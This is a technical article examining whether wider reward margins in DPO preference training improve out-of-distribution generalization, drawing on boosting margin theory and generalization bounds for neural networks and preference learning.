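# Do larger reward margins make aligned behavior generalize, or only overfit?

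## What a reward margin is and how preference training widens it

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. The model first gains knowledge and fluency from pre-training on large amounts of text, and preference training teaches it which kinds of answer people want. For each training example, a person, or an AI model standing in for one, reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. If the prompt asks how to get into a neighbor's email account, the preferred response might decline and the dispreferred one might give instructions. A prompt together with its preferred and dispreferred responses is called a preference pair, and training sets usually contain many thousands of them. The reward margin measures how far training has moved the model toward the preferred response of a pair and away from the dispreferred one.

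Widening the margin on the training pairs is easier than making a model safe out of distribution, meaning on prompts that differ in kind from the training prompts, such as a familiar request in another language or inside a story. Developers need out-of-distribution safety because no training set can include every dangerous request. Some researchers expect wider margins to help with this, while others expect a wide margin to show only that the model fits its training pairs more tightly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the training method at the center of this dispute and left its out-of-distribution behavior as an open question.

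### From comparisons to a loss

Most preference training rests on a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952. It gives every response a score, its reward r, and makes the probability that a judge prefers one response to another depend only on the difference between their rewards:

P(preferred response wins) = σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

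Here r_w is the reward of the preferred ("winning") response, r_l is the reward of the dispreferred ("losing") one, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 between the rewards gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability.

The older way to use this model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a separate reward model on the comparisons. They then train the language model to get high reward, minus a penalty for diverging from the reference model, which is a frozen copy of the language model from before preference training. A setting called beta (β) controls the strength of the penalty, so a small beta lets the language model diverge further.

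Rafailov and colleagues built their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), on the fact that this second step has an exact solution. The best possible model takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Read backwards, the same equation recovers the reward from the probabilities:

r(y) = β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

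π(y) is the probability of response y under the model in training and π_ref(y) its probability under the reference model, both given the prompt. The prompt term is the same for both responses, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains, β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)], is the implicit reward, and it makes a separate reward model unnecessary. Putting it into the Bradley-Terry formula and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss for one pair:

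loss = −log σ( β log [π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)] − β log [π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)] )

The expression inside σ is the reward margin: the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the dispreferred one.

At the start of training, the model and its reference are identical, so every margin is zero. Each step then raises the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the dispreferred one, with a weight of σ(−margin). That weight is 0.5 at the start, 0.31 at a margin of 0.8 and about 0.05 at a margin of 3. It never reaches zero, so the loss keeps falling for as long as the margin widens. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) recounts that a rival method, IPO (identity preference optimization), removes this trait.

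A margin can, in one sense, have a correct size. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) derives the model that perfect DPO training would produce if the data recorded the share α of people who prefer each response. The formula implies a margin of log(α / (1 − α)), which is 0.8 when 69% of people agree. But most datasets record only one verdict per pair rather than α. The loss treats that verdict as unanimous, which makes the ideal margin infinite.

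### One pair, worked through

Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −40 and the dispreferred one −38. (Logarithms are natural, and values this low are ordinary, since a long response is one of a vast number of possible ones.) The reference model is then about seven times likelier to write the bad response than the good one. After training, the log-probabilities are −39 and −45. With beta at 0.1, the sums are short:

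- implicit reward of the preferred response: 0.1 × (−39 + 40) = 0.1
- implicit reward of the dispreferred response: 0.1 × (−45 + 38) = −0.7
- reward margin: 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8
- predicted probability that a judge prefers the preferred response: σ(0.8) = 0.69

The difference in log-probability between the two responses has moved from −2 to +6, so the good response is now about 400 times as likely as the bad one. The reward margin is beta times that change, or 0.1 × 8 = 0.8.

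Most of the 0.8 came from making the bad response less likely. The margin would also be 0.8 if training had lowered the log-probabilities of both responses, to −45 for the good one and −51 for the bad one, which is called likelihood displacement. If training had stopped early, at −40 for the good response and −39 for the bad one, the margin would already be 0.1, even though the model would still be more likely to write the bad response.

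### Four quantities called "margin"

Papers use the word for at least four things. From here on each has its own name, and "margin" alone means the reward margin.

| Name | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward margin | Implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the dispreferred one | 0 before training, 0.8 after |
| Likelihood gap | Log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the dispreferred one, with no reference model and no beta | −2 before, +6 after |
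| Data gap | Difference between the scores that an outside reward model or annotator gives the two responses | Fixed before training; scores of 9 and 4 would make it 5 |
| Target margin | An amount in the loss by which the preferred response should win | The developer's choice; zero in plain DPO |

Developers usually watch the reward margin during a run. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual of a widely used training library, lists its average among the logged metrics as "rewards/margins". Papers define the margin differently, however. *LSC-DPO* (2026) defines a "preference margin" before multiplying by beta, which would be 8 in the example. *AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2025) rearranges the DPO loss so that "margin" means the reference model's own contribution, beta times its likelihood gap, which would stay at −0.2 throughout training. Raw margins from runs with different betas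 are also not comparable. With a beta of 0.5 instead of 0.1, the same four log-probabilities give a reward margin of 4 and a predicted preference of 98%.

The likelihood gap is closer to what users experience, because people sample text from the model itself and not from its ratio to a reference model. Chen and colleagues make this point, and they found that a range of public preference-trained models gave the preferred response the higher likelihood in fewer than 60% of pairs on common datasets. Length explains part of this, since preferred responses tend to be longer and a longer response has a lower total probability. But on one validation set, where the models ranked 40 to 42% of pairs correctly by total probability, adjusting for length raised that only to 53 to 54%. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found in *SimPO* that, among training pairs a DPO model's implicit reward ordered correctly,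 the preferred response had the lower average log-probability per token (a token is a word or a piece of one) in almost half.

The data gap is a property of the dataset, and Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) show in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* that it can disagree badly with the reward margin. In one of their examples, the outside reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the language model's implicit reward favored the correct one by 5.5. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) points out that the reward margin is zero for every pair at the first update, so pairs with a wide data gap don't start training with a larger margin. Selecting for wide data gaps also shrinks the dataset. In that study, raising the minimum gap from one point to five cut the number of selected pairs from 148,764 to 1,815,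 so runs with different minimum gaps can also differ greatly in how much data they use.

The target margin, usually written γ, enters through a more general loss, which Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, write as

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l − γ)

This loss is plain DPO when γ is zero and r_w and r_l are DPO's implicit rewards. With γ at 1, the example pair falls 0.2 short of its target, and the weight on its next update rises from 0.31 to 0.55. The loss doesn't guarantee that the model reaches the target margin, and the model may end up short of it or far past it. SimPO uses a target margin with length-averaged log-probabilities as its rewards, and Meta used one in training the reward models for Llama 2. Beta and γ can be set separately. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps beta for converting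 log-probabilities into reward units and gives the margin its own coefficient in the loss.

### What would count as overfitting

Overfitting here means that the margin grows on the training pairs while the model's ranking or behavior on new prompts does not improve. Deng and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for a loss that makes large updates on pairs the model already ranks correctly. Such updates are wasteful, but they do not necessarily worsen results on new prompts.

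"New prompts" can refer to three different tests. The easiest checks whether the model correctly ranks held-out pairs from the same source as its training data. A harder test uses pairs from another source, with other topics, wording or languages. The third gives the model a prompt and has a judge assess its response. Safety depends on what the model writes, but ranking is much easier to measure, and much of the literature reports ranking.

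A model can rank responses correctly on new prompts and still fail when the responses are reworded. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained four small models to prefer agreement over disagreement with a series of statements, using a handful of handwritten responses. The implicit reward ranked every pair of those responses correctly, even on new statements. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, accuracy fell to about 2%. Guessing would have scored 50%, so training had pushed the paraphrases in the wrong direction. Explicit reward models, which add a scoring layer on top of the same language model, stayed at 100%.

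That setup was deliberately narrow, and the damage is usually smaller. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO's implicit reward with an explicit reward model in five out-of-distribution settings and found the implicit reward less accurate by 3% on average and 7% at worst. Accuracy also depends on the kind of change. When Razin and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, a large dataset of general chat, the implicit reward ranked 65% of held-back pairs correctly, 60% after paraphrase or translation, and 72% on math and code. The last figure partly reflects how hard each test set is, but it rules out a simple rule that accuracy falls with distance from the training data.

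A model can also learn to rank responses correctly without being able to write the better one. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues gave a model descriptions of graphs and trained it to prefer Hamiltonian cycles (routes that visit every point once and return to the start) over orderings that were not. It ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, but it never produced a Hamiltonian cycle when asked for one, even for the graphs it had trained on. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) gives a general reason, which is that accuracy on fixed pairs doesn't depend on whether the model would ever write either response. In the worked example, the good response has a probability of e^(−39), roughly one in 10^17, so the model will almost certainly write something else for that prompt. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate (how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a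 rival's) rose together early in training, then moved in opposite directions once the model was far from its reference.

### Two expectations about wide margins

A wide margin might keep a pair's ranking stable when the prompt is reworded. Suppose that rewording shifts the implicit reward of each response by at most 0.3. A pair with a margin of 0.8 keeps its order, because the two shifts can reduce the margin by at most 0.6, but a pair with a margin of 0.2 may not. The idea comes from classifiers, and Meng and colleagues cite it when they introduce their target margin, noting that larger targets typically help classifiers generalize. This argument assumes that the shifts stay small while the margin grows. If training doubled every implicit reward, the margins and the shifts would both double, and no ranking would change. Razin and colleagues therefore divide margins by the overall spread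 of rewards before comparing models, but even then a wider margin doesn't reliably mean more accurate rankings. On math and code, their explicit reward models from the UltraFeedback runs had wider margins than the implicit ones (0.81 against 0.73) but ranked fewer pairs correctly (62% against 72%).

The opposite expectation is that a wide margin indicates the model has memorized surface features of its training responses. A model can widen the margin by making certain words more likely, regardless of their meaning. Razin and colleagues calculated how a single training step changes the reward of an unseen response, assuming that the model's internal representations stay fixed. Tokens the response shares with the preferred response tend to raise its reward, but a different token that would have fit in the same place can lower it, because probability given to one word has to come from its alternatives,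 including near-synonyms. For one-token responses, they proved that training drives the loss to zero, which requires the margins to grow without limit, while accuracy on pairs of unseen responses stays at exactly 50%. Real training also changes the internal representations, which could in principle prevent this failure, but it did not in the paraphrase experiment, where every parameter was free to change.

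## Evidence from boosting: do larger margins explain good generalization?

The hope that wide margins lead to good generalization comes from research on classifiers. Researchers have debated it for decades in work on boosting, which combines many weak classifiers into one accurate one. They have defined the margin exactly and proved results that connect it to test error, but in some experiments the classifier with wider margins did worse.

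### AdaBoost and its puzzle

Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published the best-known boosting algorithm, AdaBoost, in 1997. It needs a training set in which every example has a label of +1 or −1, and a base learner, which is a simple method for finding classifiers that do somewhat better than guessing. These base classifiers are often small decision trees, which sort an example through a series of yes-or-no tests. All training examples start with equal weight. In each round the base learner fits a tree to the weighted examples, and AdaBoost adds up the weight of the examples that the tree gets wrong. That sum is the tree's error, ε, and it sets the size of the tree's vote:

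α = ½ ln((1 − ε) / ε)

A tree with 30% error gets a vote of 0.42, and a tree no better than a coin flip gets zero. AdaBoost then multiplies the weight of each misclassified example by e^α and the weight of every other example by e^(−α), and rescales the weights to sum to one. The examples that the last tree got wrong now hold exactly half the total weight, so the next tree has to get some of them right to beat guessing. The final classifier is the weighted vote of all the trees.

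The voting margin of an example is the share of the vote for the right label minus the share for the wrong one. If three trees hold 50%, 30% and 20% of the vote and only the second is wrong, the margin is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A positive margin means the example is classified correctly, and a margin of 1 means every tree chose the right label.

Long runs of AdaBoost usually didn't overfit, although Freund and Schapire's first bound on its test error suggested they would, because it contained a term that grows with the square root of the number of rounds. *Boosting the Margin* (Schapire, Freund and colleagues, 1998) gave the standard example, a benchmark for recognizing the 26 letters of the alphabet. A single decision tree misclassified 13.8% of the test examples. After five rounds of AdaBoost, the combined trees made no mistakes on the training set and had a test error of 8.4%. By round 1,000,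 the classifier had grown to more than two million tree nodes, yet its test error had fallen to 3.1%.

The margins still changed after round 5, with the proportion of training examples that had a voting margin below 0.5 falling from 7.7% to zero by round 100. With 26 labels, the margin is the right label's share of the vote minus the largest share of any wrong label. Similarly, the DPO loss keeps widening a pair's reward margin long after the model ranks the pair correctly.

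### The 1998 bound, term by term

Schapire and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the training set, every voting classifier satisfies

test error ≤ (share of training examples with voting margin ≤ θ) + O( √( (ln m · ln|H| / θ² + ln(1/δ)) / m ) )

Here m is the number of training examples, |H| is the number of different base classifiers the base learner can choose from, and θ is any threshold above zero. The O(·) hides a constant factor. We can measure the first term on the training set. The second term is a complexity penalty that shrinks as m or θ grows and rises slowly as |H| grows. For infinitely many base classifiers, a related bound replaces ln|H| with a term based on the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the base classifiers can label in every possible way. The bound does not depend on the number of boosting rounds, so a vote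 among a thousand trees can have as good a guarantee as a vote among five.

The proof connects margins to generalization by approximating the full vote with a small committee of N trees, drawn at random with each tree's chance equal to its share of the vote. If an example has margin θ under the full vote, the chance that its margin under the committee falls below θ/2 shrinks like e^(−Nθ²/8). A committee of roughly (ln m)/θ² trees therefore gives nearly the same answers as the full vote. There are only |H|^N such committees, few enough that training and test results agree closely for all of them at once. On this argument, a classifier with wide margins generalizes because it is close to a much simpler one.

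The bound is loose. For large samples, its penalty term is about √(2 ln m · ln|H| / (θ² m)). With a million possible base classifiers and θ at 0.5, the penalty is 32 percentage points for 10,000 training examples, 11 for 100,000 and 4 for a million. Halving θ doubles the penalty. Schapire and colleagues said that the bound only starts to be meaningful with tens of thousands of examples, and that AdaBoost does far better in practice. They offered the bound as an explanation of the shape of the learning curves.

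The bound holds for every θ at once, so we can use the θ that gives the lowest bound. Suppose that, with 100,000 examples, 5% have margins below 0.5 and 1% have margins below 0.25. The bound is about 16% at θ = 0.5 and about 24% at θ = 0.25, so the few examples with very small margins hardly matter. The letter experiment hints that the highest margins may matter little too. Bagging, which trains each tree on a random resample of the data and gives all trees an equal vote, brought as many as half of the training examples in these experiments to a margin of 1. AdaBoost lowered some of the highest margins to raise the lowest ones, and its test error on the letters was 3.1%, compared with 6.6% for bagging.

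### Breiman's objection

The statistician Leo Breiman tried to use the theory to build a better algorithm. In *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms* (1999), he proved a bound that depends only on the smallest voting margin in the training set, θ₀. Its order is ln m · ln|H| / (θ₀² m), roughly the square of the 1998 penalty, so it is tighter when that penalty is small. The 1998 bound was a reason to think that margins in general matter, and Breiman's tighter bound looked like a better reason to think that the minimum margin matters.

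Breiman's bound is sharper only for very large samples, though. With a million base classifiers and every margin at least 0.5, both bounds are about 4% at a million training examples. At 100,000 examples, Breiman's bound is about 32%, while the other is 11 or 12%.

His algorithm, arc-gv, is AdaBoost with one change. Let ρ be the smallest margin so far. The vote of the next tree becomes

α = ½ ln((1 − ε) / ε) − ½ ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ))

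AdaBoost gives a tree with a 30% error a voting weight of 0.42, but arc-gv gives it only 0.22 once the smallest margin has reached 0.2. With a good enough base learner, arc-gv's smallest margin converges to the largest that any weighted vote could achieve. AdaBoost doesn't guarantee this.

Breiman ran both algorithms for 100 rounds with decision trees of a fixed number of leaves. With 16 leaves, arc-gv had higher margins across the whole distribution, but also higher test error in almost every case. The abstract of his paper concludes that the 1998 explanation "is not complete". Later authors often attribute a harsher conclusion to him. For example, *On the Doubt about Margin Explanation of Boosting* (Gao and Zhou, 2010) summarizes him as concluding that margin theory had failed.

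Breiman's results weakened the claim that wider margins explain AdaBoost's low error, but they did not contradict any theorem. An upper bound only limits how high the test error can be, so a classifier with a smaller upper bound can still have a higher error. Breiman's datasets were also far too small for either bound to be informative (one of them, ionosphere, has 351 examples).

### Sixteen-leaf trees: the margins came with deeper trees

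Schapire, who had co-written the 1998 paper, replied to Breiman seven years later with Reyzin. In *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, Reyzin and Schapire (2006) repeated the experiment on five datasets with 16-leaf trees. They ran it for 500 rounds because they saw no clear margin advantage for arc-gv at 100. Breiman's main finding held up. But the penalty in the 1998 bound also depends on the variety of the base classifiers, and Breiman had controlled for that only by fixing the number of leaves. Trees with 16 leaves can still differ greatly in depth, and arc-gv's were deeper on every dataset. A deeper tree applies a longer chain of tests to some examples, and many more trees are possible when depth is not restricted.

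| 16-leaf trees, 500 rounds | Tree depth, AdaBoost / arc-gv | Minimum margin, AdaBoost / arc-gv | Test error, AdaBoost / arc-gv (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 7.86 / 9.71 | 0.61 / 0.64 | 2.46 / 3.04 |
| Ionosphere | 7.23 / 8.89 | 0.77 / 0.97 | 3.46 / 7.69 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 7.41 / 7.47 | 0.88 / 0.95 | 0.96 / 1.76 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 6.70 / 7.39 | 0.49 / 0.53 | 2.04 / 2.38 |
| Splice (DNA) | 6.67 / 7.12 | 0.42 / 0.46 | 3.18 / 3.45 |

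Reyzin and Schapire also measured how much individual trees overfit by subtracting each tree's training error from its test error. The difference was larger for arc-gv on all five datasets. On breast cancer, for example, it was 4.1 points against 3.5.

This is good evidence that the two algorithms used trees of different complexity, but weaker evidence that depth accounts for the whole difference in test error. On the digits 1 and 7, the depths were almost identical and the tree-by-tree overfitting differed by only 0.1 points, yet arc-gv made nearly twice as many errors. The dramatic ionosphere result comes from test sets of 36 examples, where one mistake changes the error rate by almost three percentage points.

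### One-split trees: the minimum and the average part ways

To hold complexity fixed, Reyzin and Schapire then switched to decision stumps, which are trees with a single split and so all have the same depth. The difference between test and training error for single stumps was nearly the same under both algorithms. They ran each algorithm for 100 rounds and averaged the results over 100 trials.

| One-split trees, 100 rounds | Average margin, AdaBoost / arc-gv | Minimum margin, AdaBoost / arc-gv | Test error, AdaBoost / arc-gv (%) |
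|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.27 / 0.07 | −0.06 / −0.01 | 4.29 / 4.15 |
| Ionosphere | 0.20 / 0.09 | 0.03 / 0.01 | 9.58 / 10.27 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.36 / 0.14 | 0.06 / 0.03 | 1.10 / 1.12 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 0.20 / 0.05 | −0.07 / −0.02 | 6.28 / 6.38 |
| Splice (DNA) | 0.21 / 0.06 | −0.07 / −0.01 | 6.79 / 7.22 |

When deeper trees were unavailable, arc-gv no longer had higher margins overall. AdaBoost's average margin was at least twice as high as arc-gv's on every dataset, and its test error was lower on four of the five, though by a tenth of a point or less on two of them. Arc-gv had the lower error on breast cancer, and its minimum margin was larger on only three datasets. Later papers tend to oversimplify these results by reporting that arc-gv had the larger minimum margin and the higher error throughout.

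So the two experiments support different claims. In the 16-leaf runs, arc-gv had higher margins throughout and more complex trees. In the one-split runs, complexity was equal and AdaBoost had the better margin distribution. Neither experiment includes the case that would test the margin explanation directly. In that case, the base classifiers would be equally complex, and one algorithm would have higher margins overall and either lower or higher error. Reyzin and Schapire looked for a base learner that would produce this case but didn't find one.

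### Same trees, different votes

An older experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of margins. In 1998 Adam Grove and Dale Schuurmans built LP-AdaBoost, which takes the trees that AdaBoost has already trained and recomputes only their votes, using linear programming to make the minimum margin as large as possible. Both classifiers consist of the same trees, so their complexity cannot differ. LP-AdaBoost always achieved a larger minimum margin than AdaBoost, but it usually had a higher test error.

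*A Refined Margin Analysis for Boosting Algorithms via Equilibrium Margin* (Wang, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2011) repeated this comparison on 17 datasets, once with stumps and once with eight-leaf trees of a fixed shape. On the task of separating the first 13 letters of the alphabet from the last 13, AdaBoost with eight-leaf trees misclassified some training examples, and its smallest margin averaged −0.14. LP-AdaBoost raised that to +0.06, which means it made no training errors, but test error rose from 7.7% to 8.6%. On another dataset, Magic04, raising the smallest margin from −0.21 to −0.09 increased test error from 15.6% to 22.5%. This is probably the clearest case in the boosting literature of a larger margin, by one measure, increasing test error with everything else held fixed.

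Wang and colleagues proposed a different measure, the equilibrium margin. Their bound, like the 1998 one, combines the share of examples with margins below a threshold and a penalty that falls as the threshold rises. The equilibrium margin is the threshold that makes the bound smallest. It equals the minimum margin only if no example has a margin below it. If one classifier has a larger equilibrium margin than another, and no larger share of examples below it, its bound on generalization error is smaller.

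They then checked how often the algorithm with the lower bound also had the lower test error. With stumps, it did on 11 of the 12 larger datasets and 4 of the 5 small ones. With eight-leaf trees, it did on 8 of 12 and 1 of 5. In several of the misses, one algorithm had the larger equilibrium margin but the other had fewer examples beneath it, so the theory made no prediction. On the Image dataset, one of the successes with stumps, LP-AdaBoost had the larger equilibrium margin, fewer examples beneath it, and the lower test error. The bound was no use for forecasting the test error itself, since it exceeded 50% on most datasets.

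### How tight the bounds became

Gao and Zhou removed the premise of Breiman's argument by proving a bound on the whole margin distribution that is sharper than his. The main results are easiest to compare in shorthand. Let p be the share of training examples with margins below θ, and let K = ln m · ln|H| / (θ² m). Leaving out constants and the small term for δ, the bounds on test error are:

- 1998: p + √K
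- Breiman: K, provided that p is zero
- Gao and Zhou: p + K + √(pK)

If K is 0.01 and 1% of examples fall below θ, the 1998 bound is 0.11 and Gao and Zhou's is 0.03. Breiman's bound doesn't apply at that θ, because it requires that no examples fall below the threshold. When none do, Gao and Zhou's bound shrinks to the same order as Breiman's. After Gao and Zhou's result, the best available bound no longer favored the minimum margin.

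All of these are upper bounds, and for two decades nobody knew how much they could be improved. Grønlund, Kamma and colleagues (2019) showed in *Margin-Based Generalization Lower Bounds for Boosted Classifiers* that the answer was very little. Their construction puts almost all of the probability on one easy point and spreads the rest over about ln|H| / θ² rare points, each with probability 1/(10m). A training set of m examples misses about 90% of the rare points. The base classifiers are varied enough to give margins of θ on the training examples, but the rare points have random labels, so no classifier can beat chance on the ones missing from the training set. The resulting error is of order ln|H| / (θ² m). A more elaborate version matches Gao and Zhou's bound up to a factor of √ln m in one term.

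*Margins are Insufficient for Explaining Gradient Boosting* (Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen, 2020) raised the lower bound and conjectured that it was tight. *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets* (Larsen and Schalburg, 2025) proved an upper bound that matches it up to constants, for finitely many base classifiers and nearly all sample sizes. The proof uses the 1998 idea of a random committee but accounts more carefully for the cases in which the committee and the full vote disagree. When a fixed fraction of the examples has margins below θ, one term of the upper bound shrinks by a factor of √ln m, which is about 3.7 for a million examples.

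For AdaBoost itself, with base classifiers of VC dimension d, Høgsgaard (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost*, settled the worst-case rate. Suppose that every tree's weighted error is at most ½ − a, so that a is its advantage over guessing. After (ln m)/a² rounds, every training example has a voting margin above a/2. With a at 0.1 and 10,000 examples, that means 921 rounds and margins above 0.05. The test error is then at most of order

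d · ln(m a² / d) / (m a²) + ln(1/δ) / m

and for some data it really is that high. The best possible boosting method does better, because its rate lacks the logarithm in the first term, which is about 7 when m is a million, a is 0.1 and d is 10. Høgsgaard and Larsen (2025), in *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers*, showed that a simple change reaches the better rate on average: train AdaBoost on three separate samples and take a majority vote of the three results. So even in the setting where margin theory works best, pushing up the margins of one classifier is not the optimal strategy.

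A bound that is tight in this sense describes the worst dataset, so no better guarantee is possible from the same few quantities. On ordinary data, two classifiers with the same margins can have quite different errors, and a classifier with smaller margins can have a lower error than one with larger margins.

### Gradient boosting breaks the pattern

The 2020 paper takes its title from experiments in which this happened. Gradient boosting is the form most practitioners now use. Its trees can output any number, whereas each AdaBoost tree outputs only one of the two labels. Grønlund and colleagues compared AdaBoost with LightGBM, a popular gradient booster, over 200 rounds with trees of equal size.

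| Large trees | Test error, AdaBoost / LightGBM (%) | Mean margin, AdaBoost / LightGBM |
|---|---|---|
| Forest Cover | 3.31 / 2.91 | 0.170 / 0.028 |
| Boone | 5.89 / 5.52 | 0.311 / 0.082 |
| Higgs | 27.7 / 25.1 | 0.075 / 0.018 |
| Diabetes | 26.8 / 26.0 | 0.148 / 0.142 |

LightGBM had lower test error than AdaBoost on the three large datasets, although its mean margin was less than 30% of AdaBoost's. Reyzin and Schapire's reply doesn't work here, because LightGBM's trees were also slightly deeper on those datasets. With stumps, which all have the same depth, LightGBM had lower error on all four datasets and a smaller mean margin on three. These results are a more serious problem for the margin explanation than arc-gv was.

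The cause was how the margin is normalized. On Forest Cover, most outputs of LightGBM's trees were close to zero, and only about 1 in 5,000 exceeded 0.95 in absolute value, on a scale where each tree's largest output is 1. Suppose the first tree classifies an example correctly with an output of 1, and the next 99 trees output 0 for it. The prediction stays the same, but the margin drops from 1 to 0.01 because it is an average over all the trees.

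Grønlund and colleagues then proved a refined bound that takes this into account. It multiplies the old factor, 1/θ², by a measure of how far single trees' outputs lie from the combined vote, but the result can't go below 1/θ. On Forest Cover, that measure was 0.97 for AdaBoost and 0.025 for LightGBM. As a rough illustration, with the mean margin as θ, the refinement lowers the penalty factor from 35 to about 34 for AdaBoost and from 1,276 to about 36 for LightGBM. The refined bound puts the two algorithms in roughly the right order on all four datasets. However, the researchers designed it after seeing these results, and they describe the agreement as suggestive, not as final proof.

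### What could carry over to reward margins

A voting margin has a fixed scale. Doubling every tree's vote doesn't change the vote shares, so the margin rises only if there is a change in which trees agree or how much of the vote they hold. Reward margins have no upper limit, so the θ in these bounds has no direct counterpart in preference training until someone divides the reward margin by a suitable measure of the model's size, as theorists do with normalized margins for neural networks. The choice of divisor matters, because with LightGBM an unsuitable one made the better classifier look less certain. Averaging a reward over the tokens of a response could have a similar effect if the response has a few decisive tokens and hundreds that hardly differ between the two models.

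The lesson about distributions doesn't depend on scale. The average reward margin, which developers usually watch, can be high even when the model ranks some pairs wrongly. If 90 pairs have margins of 3 and 10 pairs have margins of −1, the average is 2.6, although the model ranks a tenth of its training pairs wrongly. If all 100 pairs had margins of 1, the average would be lower but every ranking would be right. The share of pairs below a threshold is more informative. But the results for arc-gv and LP-AdaBoost are a reason not to train only to raise the smallest margin. In preference data, the pairs with the smallest margins probably include many that people disagree about or that the annotator mislabeled.

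The argument from boosting depends heavily on all else being equal, and it took seven years for someone to notice that trees with 16 leaves each could still differ in depth. In preference training, many more things can change along with the margin. Selecting pairs for a wide data gap, for example, also shrinks the training set. A smaller beta or a longer run may widen the likelihood gap but also move the model further from its reference, which is a plausible counterpart of growing deeper trees. LP-AdaBoost is the best template for an experiment on language models because it changed only the voting weights.

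Every bound here assumes that test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, and the experiments split a single dataset at random. This evidence therefore applies to the easiest of the tests for a preference-trained model, which is ranking held-out pairs from the same source. Even the tight bounds of 2025 and 2026 guarantee nothing about a dangerous request in a language or format absent from the training set, however wide the margins are.

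## Proofs about preference learning: what margin bounds guarantee

Unlike voting margins, reward margins have no fixed scale. Doubling a network's outputs doubles its margins without changing any ranking, so an error bound based on the raw margin would fall even though the network still made the same errors.

In 2017 Peter Bartlett, Dylan Foster and Matus Telgarsky proved a bound for neural classifiers that corrects for this. It has the same form as the 1998 boosting bound, but its penalty also grows with the network's size, measured mainly by the product of the maximum factors by which each layer can stretch its input. Doubling the last layer's weights doubles both the margins and this product, so the bound stays the same. The bound therefore depends on the normalized margin, which is the margin divided by the network's size.

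The average margin on a training dashboard has no such divisor. If it rises from 1 to 2, the model may have become better at telling good responses from bad ones, or its outputs may only have grown larger. The margin also depends on the reference model. In the worked example, the trained model has a likelihood gap of 6 and the reference model a gap of −2, which gives a reward margin of 0.8. Doubling the trained model's gap to 12 raises the margin to 1.4, even though the model still prefers the same response. If the trained model's gap were −1 instead, doubling it to −2 would lower the margin from 0.1 to zero. Larger outputs therefore widen the margin only on pairs that the model already orders correctly by likelihood.

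### Early DPO training, pair by pair

Im and Li (2024), in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, avoid the problem of scale by following each margin from zero and stopping while all of them are still small. Their proof covers responses of a single token and training that changes only the last layer, a weight matrix W that turns the model's internal representation of a prompt, g(x), into a score for each token. The reward margin is then linear in the change to the weights:

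margin = β (e_w − e_l) · (W − W_ref) g(x)

Here e_w and e_l are vectors that pick out the preferred and dispreferred tokens. From this we can work out how fast the margin of any pair j grows during training on N pairs:

growth of margin j ∝ (β² / N) × sum over all training pairs i of [ σ(−margin i) × token overlap of i and j × similarity of prompts i and j ]

The token overlap is 2 if both pairs prefer the same token and reject the same token, −2 if their preferences are reversed, and 0 if they have no tokens in common. The similarity is the dot product of the two representations. So a training pair affects another pair only if they share a token and the dot product of their representations is not zero.

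The data in the theorem cover V human values, such as risk aversion. Each prompt asks whether the model would say a certain statement. For each value, the representations form two Gaussian clusters, one for statements that fit the value and one for statements that conflict with it, with Q training examples in each. Different values lie in perpendicular directions, and all the prompts share one component.

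The proof uses the fact that σ(−margin) is ½ at a margin of zero and ¼ at a margin of log 3, about 1.1. Until some margin passes that level, every pair pushes with nearly constant force, so each margin rises between two straight lines. When the upper line reaches log 3, the lower one has reached log 3 / 40, about 0.03. Every training pair then has a positive margin. New prompts from the same clusters follow almost the same path, and the share of them with a margin of zero or less is at most

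2VQ² e^(−Q/45)

In the current title of their paper, last revised in October 2025, Im and Li call the result a "theoretical scaling law". Under this law, the number of examples per value must grow with the logarithm of the number of values. For ten values, they require more than 875 examples per value. The formula gives 65% at 750 examples, 5.5% at 875 and 0.4% at 1,000. Staying below 5% would take about 880 examples per value for ten values and about 995 for a hundred.

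Those figures omit the probability that the error bound holds, which the main text gives as at least 1 − 8VQ^(9/4) e^(−m), where m is the smaller of Q^(3/4)/256 and a constant times √Q. With ten values (V = 10) and 875 examples per cluster (Q = 875), the subtracted term exceeds 100 million, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The guaranteed probability cannot become positive until Q is about 160,000. Because m grows no faster than √Q, keeping that probability high as V increases also requires Q to grow with the square of log V, faster than the advertised law.

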